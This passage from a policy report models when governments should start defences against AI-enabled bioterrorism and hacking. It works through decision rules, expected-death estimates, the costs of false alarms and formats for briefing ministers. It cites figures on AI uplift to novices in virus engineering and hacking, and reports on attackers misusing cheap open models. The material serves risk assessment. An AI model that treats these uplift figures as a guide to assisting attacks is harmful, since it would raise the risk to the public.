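In the alternative scenario, AI agents take over the planning and diagnosis that novices do badly. RAND found that chatbots gave novices no significant help with hacking, but this finding was out of date within about eight months, once researchers gave the same challenges to a coding agent. If novices succeeded 7% of the time at the end of 2026 and their odds of success then doubled every six months, their success rate would reach 25% in about 13 months, in early 2028.

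There is evidence for both scenarios. Newer models no longer make several of the planning mistakes that held novices back in DNA assembly. But even if correct plans had doubled the share of novices who completed all three tasks, that share would have been only about 10%, and people still have to do the manual work.

The average of the two dates is mid-2033, which neither scenario supports. Using that date, a government with a three-year programme might wait until 2030 to start. If the agent scenario is right, novices would have the capability more than two years before the programme began.

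Combining the probabilities instead of the dates avoids this mistake. Suppose the chance of reaching 25% by the end of 2029 is 80% in the agent scenario and 5% in the panel's. If *w* is the weight on the agent scenario, then:

P(by end of 2029) = 0.80 × w + 0.05 × (1 − w)

| Weight on the agent scenario | Chance of reaching 25% by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 27.5% |
| 50% | 42.5% |
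| 70% | 57.5% |

All the weights, and the 80% and 5%, are assumptions. In the cyber case, the 12-month programme was likely to be late even after a large change of weights, but the answer for biology depends almost entirely on the weight, so ministers should see the whole biology table. A weight of 30% is a reasonable starting point for biology, because the one clear example of agents overturning a null result comes from a different field.

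### A rule for when to start

If the lead time turns out to be longer than the response time, a government that waits can still be ready, so it gains nothing by starting today. If the lead time is shorter, every month of delay adds a month without protection. The expected gain from starting now is therefore the probability of the second case multiplied by the loss that an early start avoids. A government should begin when:

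P(lead time is shorter than response time) × loss avoided > cost

Dividing both sides by the loss gives the lowest probability that justifies starting:

P > cost / loss avoided

The loss avoided is the extra harm that starting the programme now would prevent, compared with waiting. It excludes harm that happens before the programme is ready under either choice, and harm that the programme could never prevent. The cost is likewise the extra cost of starting now.

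The calculation also has to include the time until the next decision. Suppose a programme takes 12 months to complete and ministers review every six months whether to start it. If a capability is due in 15 months, a programme started today would be ready in time, but one started at the next review would finish three months too late. The relevant probability is therefore the chance that the capability arrives within 18 months.

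In an invented cyber example, a programme costs £200 million and would avoid losses of £1 billion. The government should start if the chance is above 20%, and both estimates for the 12-month programme, 89% and 72%, are far higher. The programme is worthwhile if it would avoid losses of more than about £225 million at 89%, or about £280 million at 72%. Refining the estimate of the loss would therefore be more useful than continuing to argue about the weights.

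### From biological capability to expected deaths

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for the research organisation GovAI, estimates the loss from one kind of attack. An individual or a group of up to five people engineers a virus and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The estimate multiplies six quantities:

expected deaths a year = people × laboratory success × operational success × share who try × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

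Operational success means obtaining materials, avoiding detection and releasing the virus. Righetti estimates the first four quantities separately for three groups of people who could afford the equipment. Where AI changes a figure, the table shows its value before and after the change.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Other science and technology graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
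| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| People per million who try each year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

In this scenario, a randomised trial finds that AI lets an extra 10% of graduates make an influenza virus within three months, and AI also helps people write attack plans that a panel rates as satisfactory. Righetti puts the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic at 20%, and the death toll of such an epidemic at 2.5 million. In simulations, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, an increase that the report values at about $100 billion.

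Multiplying the central figures by hand gives similar probabilities, 0.17% a year without AI and 1.4% with it, and lets us test the assumptions. Nearly half of the increase comes from assuming that AI doubles the share of people outside the PhD group who try. Without that assumption, the risk with AI would be about 0.8% a year. Intent is also one of the quantities with the weakest evidence, and a laboratory trial can't measure it.

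The model also applies the trial's extra 10 percentage points directly to 20 million graduates worldwide. This could make the estimate too high, because trial volunteers have a laboratory, a schedule and encouragement to continue, while Righetti estimates that only about a third of attackers who put in one month would continue for three. The estimate could also be too low, because the table uses the same operational success rates with and without AI, even though the scenario includes AI help with planning attacks.

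Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates. The group's median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. The specialists' median rose only from 5,000 to 7,000, an increase one-sixth the size of Righetti's. The reviewers had read a draft containing the original estimates, so anchoring may partly explain any agreement with them.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.2% to 0.7% if a trial found 25% success with models. That increase of 0.5 percentage points is not far from Righetti's 0.85, but it is only a partial check because the two estimates define an outbreak differently and Righetti drew on an earlier survey by the same institute.

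Another problem is that the central estimates of deaths are medians, while the decision rule requires an average. The 90% range with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year, and a few very bad possibilities pull the average far above the median. If the estimates follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities this uncertain, the average is about four times the median. The increase would then be about 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000.

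These differences can reverse a decision. Suppose a country with 1% of the world's population could spend $100 million on a measure that halves the added risk, and starting now would make the measure ready a year sooner. These figures are invented. The table values every death at the rate implied by Righetti's $100 billion.

| Estimate of the added harm | Loss avoided by starting now | Chance needed to justify starting |
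|---|---|---|
| Righetti's medians, harm to this country only | $500 million | 20% |
| Specialists' medians, harm to this country only | $83 million | Never justified |
| Estimated averages, harm to this country only | $2.1 billion | 5% |
| Righetti's medians, harm to the whole world | $50 billion | 0.2% |

With the first estimate, a government should wait if the weight given to the agent scenario is below 20% and start if it is above. With any of the other three estimates, the decision is the same for every weight in the biology table. Ministers therefore need to decide whose deaths to count before analysts can say which probability matters.

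The table also assumes that 25% success in Active Site's trial is as dangerous as the result in Righetti's scenario. At that success rate, the uplift would probably be larger than 10 percentage points, since only 6.6% of novices succeeded without models. But the trial was easier in some ways than a real attempt, so the same success rate could indicate less danger.

### Estimating losses from hacking

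Researchers have started building similar models for hacking. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), led by the non-profit SaferAI, breaks attack scenarios into risk factors and estimates how these change as a model's test results improve. It links the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events before it, and draws random samples to estimate the total harm. People and language models both provide estimates using the Delphi method, in which participants revise their answers after seeing the group's. The results include the percentage increase in expected harm and how much each factor contributes to it.

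A government can use that breakdown to decide what to protect first. If most of the added harm comes from a larger number of attempts, automatic blocking may help more than better protection for a few important systems. The hardest part is linking a test score to a step in a real attack. If a set of hacking puzzles requires different skills from stealing a company's data, experts can't sensibly estimate how a high score changes the chance of a theft.

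Tests on real products give a better starting point. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30% of the medium ones, up from 15%. It solved none of the hardest. A loss model should therefore treat weakly and strongly protected systems separately, because expected losses will rise much sooner for the weakly protected ones.

There are signs this has begun. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining hacking frameworks with cheap open models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. For organisations with these weaknesses, the lead time is already zero. The forecast for Zero Energy applies to better-defended organisations, and a government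 that used it for everyone would protect the weakest ones too late.

### What false alarms cost

A government that prepares for a threat that doesn't arrive loses more than the money it spends. Compulsory checks on DNA orders slow down legitimate research, and security staff who work on an urgent programme neglect other tasks. People may also ignore the next warning. If *F* is the extra cost of a false alarm, the rule becomes:

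P × loss avoided > cost + (1 − P) × F

Suppose a false alarm would make organisations respond 10% less to the next warning, and a full response to that warning would avoid £1 billion of losses. *F* is then £100 million. In the earlier cyber example, this raises the probability needed from 20% to 27%:

(200 + 100) / (1,000 + 100) ≈ 27%

A government that follows the rule will still have many false alarms. If it always acted when the chance was exactly 27%, it would be wrong nearly three times out of four, even though each decision was reasonable. Officials should explain this before the first alarm, because the same explanation will sound like an excuse if they first give it after a false one.

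Dividing a programme into parts makes a wrong forecast less damaging. Drafting a law, agreeing contracts and choosing which systems to replace first are cheap and save months later, so a 5% chance of the dangerous capability may be enough to justify them. Replacing the systems or making compliance with the law compulsory can wait until the probability is higher. The rule for when to act should be applied to each part separately, using that part's cost and response time.

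It can also take months to find out whether an alarm was false. Three months after the Five Eyes warning of June 2026, nobody had observed a matching rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) described a similar situation on 3 November. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a marked rise that had begun in September. Anyone who dismissed the June warning that autumn would have done so while attacks were increasing.

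A warning should include the measure and date by which people can judge it. On 3 November, the head of the NCSC warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. A testable version would be "a 60% chance that the NCSC records more incidents in the first half of 2027 than in any previous half-year".

### What to tell ministers

Ministers need a short report that they can compare with the previous one. For the cyber forecast, it could look like this, with an invented dissent:

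| Item | Report of 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Question | When will a developer publish the parameters of a model that solves Zero Energy in at least one of ten attempts? |
| Range | Median mid-March 2027; 90% range from early January 2027 to early April 2028 |
| Chance of being late | 42% for measures that take three months; 89% for the 12-month programme |
| Main assumptions | A 50% weight on a lag of 4 to 7 months; a 20% weight on developers struggling or holding back |
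| Dissent | One analyst gives the slow scenario a 50% weight, which lowers the 89% to 72% |
| Events that would change the forecast | An open-weight model runs its own code through ExploitBench's browser flaws; a leading developer stops publishing parameters; thieves steal a closed model |
| Next review | 8 March 2027, or within a week of any of these events |
| Past scores | AISI's 4.7-month trend: forecast 23 months, actual 7. July lag: forecast August to November 2026 for a model equal to Mythos Preview, probably correct |

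The report should give the dissent's own number and reason, because a minister can't tell from "some analysts are less certain" whether the disagreement affects the decision. Here it doesn't, since 72% is still far above 27%. In biology, a dissent about the agent scenario could change the decision, so it should go at the top of the report.

Between reports, analysts can update the weights with a calculation instead of starting again. If no open-weight model has solved Zero Energy by 3 April 2027, that rules out the first two scenarios. The third keeps three-quarters of its original 25%, or 18.75%, and the slow scenario keeps all of its 20%. Rescaled to total 100%, these become 48% and 52%, and the median moves from mid-March to mid-July 2027. A few months without a solution would therefore move the forecast later, but would not show that the threat had gone away.

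A new trial would change the biology weights in the same way. Suppose Active Site runs a trial of mid-2027 models with 77 participants. The agent scenario predicts a success rate of about 13%, and the panel's scenario about 7%. Twelve successes would be about 22 times as likely in the agent scenario as in the panel's, which would raise the agent scenario's weight from 30% to about 91%. Six successes would instead lower it to about 13%. These figures assume that one of the two scenarios is right, so analysts should keep some weight for other explanations.

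Each report should stay on file unchanged so that officials can score it later. If an open-weight model solves Zero Energy by 8 December 2027, the main forecast of 89% gets a Brier score of 0.01 and the dissenting 72% gets 0.08. If none does, the scores are 0.79 and 0.52. After scoring several such forecasts, officials can give more weight to the analysts and methods with lower scores.
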